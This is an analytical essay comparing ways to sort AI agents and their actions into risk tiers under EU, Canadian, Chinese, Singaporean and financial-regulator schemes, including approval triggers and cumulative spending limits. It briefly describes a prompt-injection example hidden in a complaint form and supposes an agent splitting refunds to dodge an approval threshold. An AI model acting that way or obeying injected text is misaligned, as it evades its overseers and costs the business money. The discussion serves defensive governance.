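This agent is also an AI system, but neither route makes it high-risk. It is not part of a product covered by Annex I. The closest entry in Annex III is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An ordinary company's customer database is none of these. The entry on credit covers evaluating people's creditworthiness, which paying a supplier's invoice does not involve.

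An agent that can only read CVs and recommend candidates must therefore meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that could ruin the company overnight faces none of them. This is hard to defend if the tiers are meant to reflect expected harm. A mistaken ranking may deprive one applicant of a job, but the loss of the database could put 200 employees out of work.

The result could also change with the provider's advertising. If the provider sold the second agent as a worker for any task in any department, paragraph 12 could make it high-risk because customers might use it for recruitment, even though its power to delete the database would be unchanged. A provider that described its agent precisely would avoid the tier, even though its customers might face the greater danger.

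### Whether a list of uses misses dangerous actions

The second agent illustrates the main criticism of the EU scheme, that a list of uses does not account for what a system can do. Osmond and Jego's proposal to regulate tool permissions would cover this agent, because its danger comes from its access to the database and the bank account. Similarly, an agent that maintains a hospital's patient records would probably be outside the critical infrastructure entry, which does not name hospitals, even though a missing record could lead to the wrong treatment.

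The best defence of the high-risk list is that it protects people who can't protect themselves. A job applicant can't inspect the software that rejects her, whereas a company that gives an agent access to its own money has good reason to be careful and can set limits or keep backups. This explains why hiring is on the list and supplier payments are not. The defence is weaker when the company's mistake hurts others, such as customers whose orders disappear or employees who don't get paid.

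The Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they meet the risk criteria in Article 7. It does this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either extends the period. An agent that makes payments from consumers' bank accounts might fit under essential private services. An agent that deletes a company's database fits none of the eight areas, so lawmakers would have to add a new area to cover it.

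The 2026 amendment to the Act added two bans to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 but left Annex III unchanged. It does mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to test. This may improve the testing of agents that are already high-risk, but it does not bring any new agent into the tier. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum has begun to discuss agents as a possible subject for its work.

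Another reply is that the Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, including the large language models that run most agents. Providers of the most capable models must manage systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers arising from what these models can do. An EU code of practice describes how they can comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must decide who oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

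These duties are most useful when the danger comes from the model itself. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk. The Commission did not need to identify a listed use before asking. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

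Even if well enforced, the duties on model developers would do little to protect the company's database. The developer of the language model did not give the agent permission to delete the database, and may not know that the agent exists. The company could also run the agent on a smaller model to which the systemic-risk duties do not apply.

The 2026 amendment strengthened enforcement for some agents. The Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. It can demand access to these systems, inspect premises and impose fines. One authority can therefore examine both an agent and its model, which makes sense because either could cause a failure. But the Office can enforce only the duties the Act already contains.

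Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss, so a company whose agent could delete customer records needs suitable safeguards, such as backups. That duty does not cover product designs or payments to suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, and under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant ones also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Security rules help more when an attacker takes control of the agent than when the agent misunderstands an instruction to "clear out the old records".

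The criticism is therefore right about the second agent, but adding every agent with powerful tools to Annex III would be a poor solution. The full high-risk requirements would then apply to an agent that can delete only temporary files, or one that needs two signatures for every payment. A narrower rule could require a backup the agent cannot reach and approval for large transfers. For now, the company has to put those safeguards in place itself.

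## Criteria for placing a use or an action in a tier

A company must decide which of its agent's actions most need safeguards to protect its database and bank account. The European Commission faces a similar question when it considers adding a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Paragraph 2 of *Article 7* requires the Commission to consider eleven criteria but does not weight them, and the new use must be at least as risky as those already on the list. Most of the criteria would suit a company or a benefits office equally well, because they concern the effects of a mistake and who is affected.

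### What each criterion measures

Severity is how bad the harm is for each person it reaches. Article 7(2) calls this intensity and lists it in the same point as the number of people affected, but one can be high when the other is low. A claimant may lose her home because of a wrong suspension, while a misspelt street name in 50,000 letters does little harm to anyone. The same point also covers harm that falls disproportionately on a particular group, so an error that affects only claimants with foreign names is worse than the number of people affected would indicate.

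Article 7(2) has no separate criterion for the likelihood of harm. Instead, the Commission looks at how widely people use a system, whether it has already caused harm, and whether authorities have received reports or documented allegations about it. This is solid evidence for an old system, but a new one may have no complaints only because nobody has used it yet.

Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effects. The Commission must consider the technical means of correcting an outcome, so a backup counts in favour of an agent that might delete files. But an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The benefits office could therefore hardly argue that a wrong suspension is minor because it can repay the money. This rule is sensible because repayment does not undo harm such as an eviction.

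Speed is how soon the harm follows the action. Article 7(2) does not include it, although it often determines whether there is time to reverse an action before it does harm. If a bank holds a transfer until the evening, the company has an afternoon to notice a wrong account number, but if the money leaves within seconds, the company has to ask the recipient to return it.

Dependence is how much people need the outcome and how hard it is for them to opt out. Vulnerability is how weak their position is relative to the organisation using the system, for example because of their age, knowledge or economic circumstances. A wealthy taxpayer depends on the tax office because there is no other, but she can pay an accountant to dispute its decisions. A benefits claimant is usually both dependent and vulnerable, so a mistake is more likely to go uncorrected and to hurt her.

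One criterion is whether the person affected can find out about a decision, challenge it and have it corrected in time. Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act covers this by counting the redress available under existing EU law, excluding claims for damages. That exclusion is right, because damages compensate for harm that has already happened. A six-month appeal has much the same weakness, because someone with rent due this month may be harmed before it is decided.

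The last criterion, autonomy, is a poor basis for a tier on its own because more autonomy does not always mean more risk. Article 7(2) lists autonomy, together with a person's ability to override the system, as only one of eleven factors.

The Commission must also consider the system's intended purpose, the sensitivity of its data, how well existing law prevents the harm, and the benefits of using the system. Benefits are an odd criterion for a tier because they are a good reason to allow a dangerous system but don't reduce the supervision it needs if it makes mistakes. The best argument for including them is that strict duties can delay a system that would save lives.

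This list gives a regulator criteria to consider but no way to resolve conflicts between them. For example, a wrong transfer may be severe but unlikely, while a wrong reminder may be trivial but common. Regulators and researchers have combined the criteria in several ways, starting with a simple grid.

### A grid for medical software

In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, uses a grid to sort medical software by the patient's condition and by how much the software's output matters to the medical decision. Category IV is for software with the highest impact.

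| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. With a serious condition, errors can cause unnecessary procedures or lasting damage, but there is usually time to notice them. A non-serious condition develops slowly and needs only minor treatment.

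Software counts as treating or diagnosing if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon, or if it delivers therapy through a connected device. It counts as driving the next step if it helps choose the next test or treatment, and as informing if its output will not trigger action in the near term. A program that distinguishes two kinds of acute stroke so that doctors can choose a treatment is in Category IV. One that analyses heart rate to help a doctor diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in Category II, and one that stores old blood pressure readings is in Category I.

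Two further rules prevent a manufacturer from choosing whichever row suits it. Software for several conditions belongs in the highest category that applies to any of them. If patients or other laypeople use software for a serious condition without specialist support, the condition counts as critical.

The grid does not include likelihood. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) helps explain why this is reasonable. There is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, so IMDRF suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating, where possible, how likely the failure is to cause harm. It also recommends choosing the category before adding any safety measures. A well-tested program and a poorly tested one then get the same category, which is acceptable because the category determines how much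 testing to require.

A more serious weakness of the grid is that a low rating on one axis offsets a high rating on the other. Software that only informs doctors about critically ill patients is in Category II, along with software that treats minor complaints. Doctors tend to trust a machine's output, so wrong background information about a stroke patient could be far more dangerous than the wrong treatment for a mild condition.

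The IMDRF grid is a good model for a first sorting because anyone who disagrees with a result can see which of the two judgements to dispute. IMDRF did not design it as a legal classification, and regulators are free to ignore it.

### Canada's four levels

Canada uses a longer method for its federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels, which depend largely on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The table follows the 2023 text.

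| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Human role | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None required in each decision | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | None required in each decision | No special approval |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person intervenes at set points and makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
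| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Same as Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the monitoring of systems, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the boundary between Levels II and III. It proposed that, for systems at the lower levels, people should check the system's quality and be able to override its decisions, and that a senior official should approve every system.

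According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers advice as well as decisions, including any score, recommendation or summary that an officer receives while deciding a client's case. It also covers rule-based software that replaces or assists human judgement, but not a program that merely applies an age limit set in a regulation. If a federal department ran the benefits agent, the agent's flag, recommendation and suspension would therefore all need an assessment.

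Suspending a claimant's payments is hard to place in a level. If the department usually corrects mistakes within a week, the effects look short-term and reversible, which points to Level II and would let the agent suspend payments alone. If the suspension leads to the claimant's eviction, the effects belong in Level III or IV. The Directive describes what decisions at each level "will often lead to", so a department could go by the usual case and choose Level II even if one wrong suspension in 50 led to an eviction. For a decision like this, the department should consider the worst outcome it can reasonably expect among its claimants.

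### How the questionnaire sets the level

Departments determine the level by filling in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, rather than choosing one directly from these descriptions. In May 2026, the tool had 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% gives Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

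The questions about impact, including its reversibility and duration, are worth up to 52 points. Those about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, are worth up to 55, and the type of decision is worth up to 8. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and decision type, and no points anywhere else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That would put it in Level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision. A real system with such serious effects would also score points in other areas, but it would need about 27 of them to reach Level III. Irreversibility is decisive in the descriptions of the levels, but on the questionnaire a system with irreversible effects can still get a low total if its data and algorithm add few points.

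Another 41 questions concern safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for these, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. The deduction moves a system with 90 risk points (53%, Level III) to 76.5 points (45%, Level II). Any risk score from 87 to 99 also drops from Level III to Level II.

The deduction rewards departments for real work, but it can let other safeguards replace the most important one, the official who would have stopped a wrong decision. IMDRF's order is better because if the department sets the level first, good record-keeping cannot replace that official. Departments could still get credit for their safeguards through lighter reporting or less frequent reviews.

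### A numerical score for agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for the AI agents of banks and other financial institutions:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the greatest harm an agent's output could do, from 1 to 10. *A* is its autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. *T* is the total points for the agent's tools, up to 20. A tool that only reads internal data counts for 0.5 points, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, counts for 5. The highest possible score is 38. An agent with 28.5 or more is in the strictest tier, and one below 15.2 is in the lowest.

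An agent that executes trades, with *I* = 10, *A* = 5 and *T* = 13, scores 35.2 and belongs in the strictest tier. The cap on *T* keeps agents with many harmless tools from scoring too high. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's example, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. If they had added the tool points to *I* × *A*, the indexer would have scored 32, almost as much as some agents that can move money.

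The cap also prevents irreversible tools from adding more than 8 of the 38 points. Suppose a company's payment agent could do the maximum harm, so *I* = 10. Each transfer goes through after an hour unless a manager cancels it, so *A* = 2. With one tool for wire transfers, *T* = 5 and the agent scores 14. This puts it in the lowest tier, where the proposal requires only checks on the overall pattern of its outputs, even though it could empty the company's account if no manager cancelled the transfer within the hour.

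If the company registered a second, identical transfer tool, the score would rise to 16 and the agent would move up a tier without being able to do anything new. The formula is useful for ranking many agents quickly, but a company should not use it to decide which transfers need approval.

### How an average hides a catastrophe

The questionnaire and the formula share a fault that is easiest to see in a plain average. Suppose a hospital scores two actions from 1 (low) to 5 (high). In the first, an agent changes the dose on one patient's drug pump after a nurse approves the change, and a wrong dose could kill the patient. In the second, an agent reschedules clinic appointments, and its mistakes make several dozen patients wait longer.

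| Criterion | Changing a dose | Rescheduling appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 3 |
| Irreversibility | 5 | 3 |
| Likelihood of error | 1 | 3 |
| Number of people affected | 1 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Averaging the scores puts rescheduling in a higher tier than the dose change, which could kill someone. Multiplying them widens the gap, giving the dose change 25 and rescheduling 243. The scores are only ranks. A death is far more than five times as bad as a trivial inconvenience, but the scale puts only four steps between them, and no calculation on the scores can recover the real difference.

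Different weights would help in this example, but another combination of low scores could still outweigh a catastrophe. The usual remedy is to set a minimum tier based on the worst score. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which sorts access to AI systems, gives each system the highest tier that any criterion indicates. A developer therefore can't lower the tier of a powerful system by declaring that it is for education. Under the same rule, the dose change would go into the hospital's strictest tier and the rescheduling into the middle one.

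If this rule applies to every criterion, though, it puts too many actions in the top tier. A newsletter that goes to two million people would score 5 for the number affected and need the same supervision as the drug pump. It would be better to let only severity and irreversibility set the minimum tier. The other criteria could then raise an action's tier but never lower it. A harmful action that affects thousands of vulnerable people would still end up in a strict tier, but the newsletter would not.

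The hospital also needs a rule about which outcomes count, because almost any action could lead to a death in unlucky enough circumstances. A rescheduled appointment, for example, might delay a cancer diagnosis. Following IMDRF's suggestion about probability, the hospital should assume that the agent makes the mistake and then consider how likely that mistake is to lead to a death. A tenfold overdose would often be fatal. Postponing a routine check would rarely lead to a death, but postponing a cancer referral might, so the hospital should score referrals separately from routine checks.

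### Small error rates and many actions

The dose change got a likelihood score of 1, which may be fair for a single change, but an agent repeats its actions. If each action fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 63% over 1,000 actions. Over 10,000 actions, at least one failure is almost certain, and the hospital should expect about ten.

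To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 actions below 5%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take nearly 60,000 test actions without a failure. Few hospitals could run that many realistic tests, which is a good reason to cap the dose in software that the agent can't change.

Failures are often correlated. One faulty payroll feed might cause 100 wrong suspensions on the same day and none for the rest of the year. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than the formula gives, although the average number of failures may be the same. Clustered errors can be easier to notice, which helps when the actions are reversible. If the actions are irreversible, all the harm may be done before anybody looks.

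An organisation should therefore score likelihood across all the actions it expects an agent to take in a year, not for a single action. Otherwise, the office could give every suspension a low score and still make hundreds of mistakes. The AI Act's criterion on how widely people use a system also supports this approach.

### Who scores, and how far raters agree

In most of these schemes, the organisation that wants to use a system also scores it. A Canadian department completes its own questionnaire. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's proposal, the business unit that owns an agent scores its impact, and the bank's chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. The people who score a system know it best, but a high score means they face extra reviews, launch more slowly and need more staff.

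*MAIAM* compares developers, regulators and an independent evaluation body as candidates for assigning tiers. Developers are fast, but nobody verifies their work. Regulators have authority, but their thresholds tend to be coarse and slow to set. The paper recommends the independent body, which would assign tiers using published evaluations and what developers declare about purpose and safety. This would work well for a few powerful models, but it would be too slow for a company with hundreds of agents whose tools change every month. A realistic alternative is for such a company to score its own agents and have outsiders audit a random sample.

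Independent raters can still disagree in good faith. Published figures on how often raters agree are hard to find for any of these schemes, but IMDRF's examples suggest that the boundaries are unclear. The 2014 document puts sound therapy for tinnitus (ringing in the ears) in Category III as treatment of a serious condition. But it also describes the treatment needed as minor, which fits its definition of a non-serious condition and would lead to Category II. In 2025, IMDRF wrote that it did not intend to prescribe a single correct category for any device.

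Scorers are likely to disagree more when the harm is to people's rights. A finance manager might call a suspension reversible because the office can repay the money, while a housing adviser who has seen evictions would call it permanent. Teichmann observes that under the AI Act, developers make many such choices at first, and regulators and standards bodies are expected to work out acceptable levels over time. Until they do, two people should score each important action separately and discuss any criterion on which they differ by more than a point. If they still disagree about severity or irreversibility, the higher score should stand.

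Departments also have an incentive to score low, and some of Canada's rules make this problem worse. If officials don't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied how long its mistakes last can therefore score lower than one that has. This is somewhat excusable at the start of a project, when many answers are unknown, because departments must repeat the assessment before launch. But in the repeat assessment, an unknown answer about reversibility should get the highest score, so that departments have a reason to find out.

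Canada has two useful checks. Departments must publish their results, and outside experts must review projects at Levels II to IV (Government of Canada, 2025). However, the department selects the reviewers, and Level I projects need no review. Projects that a department has wrongly scored as harmless are among those that most need a second opinion, so some reviews should go to randomly selected Level I projects.

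Scores should also change when new evidence comes in. The 2024 draft would have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where officials overrode the system. If the benefits office had scored mistaken suspensions as rare and brief, a year of these records would show how many claimants complained and how long they waited for their money.

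## Sorting an AI agent's individual actions

An online shop's AI agent for handling complaints might look up a customer's order, write to her and refund her money. These three actions belong in different tiers because they differ in severity and reversibility. If the agent opens the wrong order and notices in time, nobody is worse off. If it sends her a message meant for somebody else, she may read it before the shop discovers the mistake. If it refunds the wrong person, the shop has to ask for the money back and may not get it.

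A single tier for the whole agent would be wrong for most of its work. Suppose it handles 1,000 complaints a day, with six lookups and one message for each, and pays a refund for one in ten. An employee who approved all 7,100 actions at ten seconds each would need almost 20 hours a day. If she approved only the 100 refunds, she could spend two minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes.

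Sorting by type of tool is a good start, but each type covers very different actions. A message that gives a delivery date is harmless compared with one that admits legal fault. Even lookups carry some risk. IMDA, the Singaporean authority, warns that an agent with access to personal data may leak it, especially if it stores the data between sessions. Lookups also expose an agent to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a customer could write in the complaint form that the agent must refund every order she has placed.

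### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Item 6, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, distinguishes among decisions "reserved exclusively for users", those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make autonomously. Users must keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them. Agents must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

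The user's final say means little once an agent has made a payment that nobody can recover. The most practical reading is therefore that an agent should act autonomously only if the user can still cancel or undo the action. Item 6 does not state this, and it does not assign specific actions to the three classes. Geopolitechs lists the questions this leaves for product designers, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files or approve loans.

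The scheme suits a personal assistant on a phone, where the user sets the goal and bears the consequences. It suits a benefits office less well, because the user there is the official, and item 6 gives the final say only to users, not to the claimant who loses her income.

Item 11 also sorts agents by sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and can require companies to file information about their agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mostly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An agent that pays invoices for a small office could face much lighter rules than one that makes similar payments for a bank.

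It is unclear whether item 6 binds companies by itself. The Opinions read more like a work plan for government than a law companies could break. Item 11 ties filing, testing and recalls to existing laws and standards, and item 3 supports new mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Binding duties will probably come from those standards and from decisions by sector regulators.

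China is also unlikely to demand approval for many everyday actions. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks of agents, but also cites a national target for 2027 of more than 70% adoption of AI agents, new smart devices and similar applications.

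### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore's guidance is more specific about when an agent should stop and ask. In version 1.5 of its framework, last updated on 5 June 2026, IMDA gives four occasions for human approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
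- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The entry on unusual behaviour is especially useful because it compares an action with what the agent normally does. For example, a €30 refund is ordinary on its own but unusual if it is the fifteenth to the same customer in a week.

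The entry on irreversible actions is too broad to apply literally. A complaints agent that needed approval for every reply would save the shop little work. The shop could reasonably let it send delivery updates from a template and require approval only for messages that admit fault or promise money.

IMDA also advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, instead of giving the reviewer long logs. For a complex task, it may be better for the reviewer to edit the agent's plan before work begins. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the reviewer to write down their reasons before they approve or refuse.

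The framework recommends refusing an action by default if no approver is available or no policy covers the action. Without this rule, every new tool would start in the most lenient tier. Refusal is a safe default for a refund, which can wait, but it could be dangerous when an agent needs to shut a leaking gas valve. An organisation should therefore choose the default separately for actions where delay causes harm.

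### How two companies drew the lines

One of the framework's case studies describes a complete set of tiers. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
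|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer later audits a selection |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

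The scheme is easy to use because employees and engineers can tell in advance who will handle a request. However, Dayos treats every Tier 1 action as reversible, and a password reset is reversible only if the right person asked for it. If an attacker impersonates an employee and uses a reset to get into her account, a second reset will lock him out but will not recover the files he copied. The boundary between Tier 1 access requests and Tier 3 permission changes also needs care, since both can let someone into a system.

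If nobody can realistically check an action, a company might let the agent take it unsupervised to save effort, or it might prohibit the agent from taking it. Prohibiting it is better when a mistake would be severe.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, varies how long an approval lasts by type of action. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can become permanent for a project or for that command. Users can loosen these defaults for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

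Lasting permissions reduce the number of approval requests, which matters because reviewers who face too many tend to approve them automatically. But a developer who grants a lasting permission also approves commands she has not yet seen. In IMDA's example, a developer has permitted a command that fetches documentation, and a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can detect the difference and request approval again, but only if its monitoring flags the new command as suspicious.

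### Approval triggers in finance

Banks must apply tiers to far more actions than a coding team does. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft practices for AI in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October.

The draft and final versions differ in emphasis. The draft favoured having people oversee the limits on an agent's autonomy instead of approving each decision, which does not scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. As the number of agents grew, other AI systems would monitor them and alert people when their behaviour drifted. Under the final version, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

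The draft was right about scale. One bank in the final report uses an agentic system to monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day (葉, 2026, *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*). At ten seconds per signal, checking them all would take nearly 28,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, though other changes may have contributed.

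Triggers can keep most of that speed. A bank could let its agent decline suspicious card payments alone but require approval before it closes an account or sends more than €10,000 to a new recipient. People would then spend their time on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

According to 葉, the final version also introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only the permissions and access its task requires, and recommends a unique identifier for every agent. Least agency should be applied before any approval rule. If the complaints agent never needs to change the shop's own bank details, removing that ability is safer than asking an employee to refuse each attempt.

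The FSB dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as quoted by Reuters. This is a sensible change. A manager who tells a new employee to use common sense with refunds can expect her to know not to refund the same customer 40 times, but a shop that uses an agent has to write that limit down and enforce it.

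None of this is binding. The June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the practices as a menu and expects more from large institutions and critical functions than from small firms and low-risk uses. The practices may still have considerable influence, because the FSB's members include 71 financial authorities and central banks from 25 jurisdictions. But each firm chooses its own triggers, so two banks could follow the same advice and set their thresholds at €500 and €50,000.

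In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The wide audience makes sense because a customer might ask an agent in a messaging app to move her savings. Her bank can check the amount and the recipient, but the app can better check whether she asked for the transfer.

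### Four tiers for an agent's actions

A company could sort its agent's actions into four tiers: automatic, notify, approve and forbid. In the shop, lookups could be automatic. The agent could pay small refunds and notify an employee, wait for approval before paying large ones, and have no power to change the shop's bank details.

The notify tier falls between acting alone and asking first. It works well if the person who gets the notice can still reverse the action, for instance by cancelling a refund before the bank sends it that evening. If the money leaves within seconds, the notice can only help prevent the next mistake. An employee who gets 300 notices a day will also probably stop opening them.

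The TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC), from July 2026, instead rates whole agents and sets stricter controls for those with more autonomy. This helps a company with hundreds of agents decide which to examine first. But a rating for the whole complaints agent doesn't separate a large refund, which the agent should wait to make, from a lookup it can carry on with. A company can use both methods by rating its agents first and then sorting the actions of the riskiest ones.

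According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD rates AI agents on five levels of agency and uses the rating to set controls on their actions. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, while the highest levels require software that enforces the company's policies as the agent works.

### Forty refunds of €49

Suppose the shop requires approval for any refund of €50 or more, and its agent pays 40 refunds of €49 each. Each is below the threshold, so no employee sees them, but together they cost the shop €1,960.

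This could happen for several reasons. A fraudster may have discovered the threshold and filed 40 small complaints. The agent may have split one large refund into small ones to avoid waiting, because it was instructed to resolve complaints quickly. Or the agent may have done nothing wrong, because a van broke down and 40 customers each deserve €49 for a late parcel.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With a €20 threshold, the agent could still pay 100 refunds of €19, totaling €1,900, and an employee would have to approve many more legitimate refunds. A human clerk would need hours to process a few hundred refunds, and colleagues might notice. An agent can process them in minutes, so a threshold for single actions doesn't usefully limit the total.

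A second agent may not help either. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. If the second agent checks refunds one at a time, it too will let all 40 through.

### Limits on the total

A cumulative limit applies to the sum of an agent's actions over a period, so that many small actions can't add up to a large total without review. Suppose the shop adds a limit of €500 a day. The agent can pay ten refunds of €49, for a total of €490, but it must ask for approval before paying an eleventh, which would raise the total to €539.

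Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy technology company, uses such a limit for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, based on salaries plus a margin. The director also specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates and the caps on expenses. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks any that exceed them.

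A payroll ceiling is easy to set because the company knows roughly what it will owe. Payroll also needs the detailed limits, since an agent could stay below the ceiling while overpaying one employee and underpaying another. Refunds are harder to predict, so the shop would have to base its limit on its own records. If only 5% of past days had refunds above €500, a limit at that level would require extra approvals on about 18 days a year, which seems reasonable.

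No single limit is enough. The table shows how several could work together.

| Limit | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| €50 per refund | One large mistaken refund | Many small refunds |
| €100 per customer each month | Repeated refunds to one person | A fraudster with 20 accounts |
| €500 per day for the whole shop | A sudden run of small refunds | A leak of €490 every day |
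| €5,000 per month for the whole shop | A slow leak | Smaller losses, which an audit has to find |

The daily limit should apply to any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight instead, the agent can pay €490 at 23:50 and another €490 at 00:10. Without the monthly limit, the shop could lose €490 a day, or €14,700 in 30 days.

The shop must also decide whose actions to add up. If it runs ten agents and gives each a daily limit of €500, together they can pay out €5,000 a day. Some agents can also create other agents to help with a task, and IMDA notes that current identity systems have difficulty with this kind of delegation. A unique identifier for each agent makes it easier to trace which agent made each payment, but if every identifier has its own limit, the total they can pay out grows with each new agent. The shop should therefore apply the limit to the total paid from the refund account.

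When the agent reaches the limit, the employee needs to see the whole series of refunds. A request that shows only a €49 refund for a late parcel looks harmless, and she will probably approve it. If the request also lists the ten earlier refunds and their total, she can check whether the parcels were late.

She should be able to approve a further fixed amount for a stated reason, such as up to €1,500 for customers whose parcels were on the broken-down van. If her approval simply reset the counter to zero, the agent would need to ask only three times during the 40 refunds, and 37 would go through without individual approval. If every refund after the tenth needed its own approval, she would have to handle 30 requests.

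IMDA suggests rate limits to prevent excessive use of tools. A rate limit restricts the number of actions, not their value. At 20 refunds an hour, the agent would take about two hours to pay all 40, which gives an employee time to notice but doesn't cap the loss if nobody is watching.

### Combinations that a total cannot measure

Cumulative limits work well for money because the shop can add up euros. They also work for some uses of data. Looking up one customer's address is routine, but an agent that looks up 50,000 in a night may be preparing a serious leak. A limit on the number of records would stop it.

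Other combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an ordinary e-mail, are dangerous even if each step happens only once. No sensible limit on the number of files or e-mails would prevent such a leak. The tier of the second action has to depend on the first. For example, after the agent opens a customer's bank details, any message to an outside address needs approval.

To find such combinations, IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which developers map how untrusted data could move through a system. Developers can use the same method to trace how confidential data could leave it. But a complaints agent reads personal data in almost every case, so a strict rule based on this tracing would soon send nearly every message to an employee for review.

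Terminal 3 avoids much of this problem by keeping sensitive data away from the agent. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside the secure hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes, so it cannot disclose the details themselves. This is better than an approval rule when the agent can work without those details, but an agent that has to discuss a customer's medical complaint will need to read it.

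Approving a plan in advance can also reveal a harmful combination of actions. An employee who sees a plan to pay 40 refunds of €49 can judge them together, which she couldn't do if they reached her one by one. Software must then check that the agent keeps to the plan. EU law also treats linked parts together when classifying a high-risk system, but the resulting tier does not limit what the system may spend or disclose.

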